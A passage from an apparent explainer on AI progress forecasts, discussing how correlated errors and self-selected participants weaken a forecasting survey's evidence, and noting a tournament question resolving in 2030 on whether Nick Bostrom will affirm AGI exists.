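independent errors. With five questions and a correlation of 0.6, an invented figure, that is about 1.5. The survey is therefore weak evidence that the same people would do as well in another year.

The participants also chose to take part, and many follow AI closely, so their results may not carry over to researchers or officials who rarely make forecasts. People who expected rapid progress have looked accurate in years when progress was rapid, but they might not do as well in a slowdown.

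Most of these forecasts were made one or two years ahead, and even the tournament's settled questions covered only about three years. Its next group of questions is due to be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.
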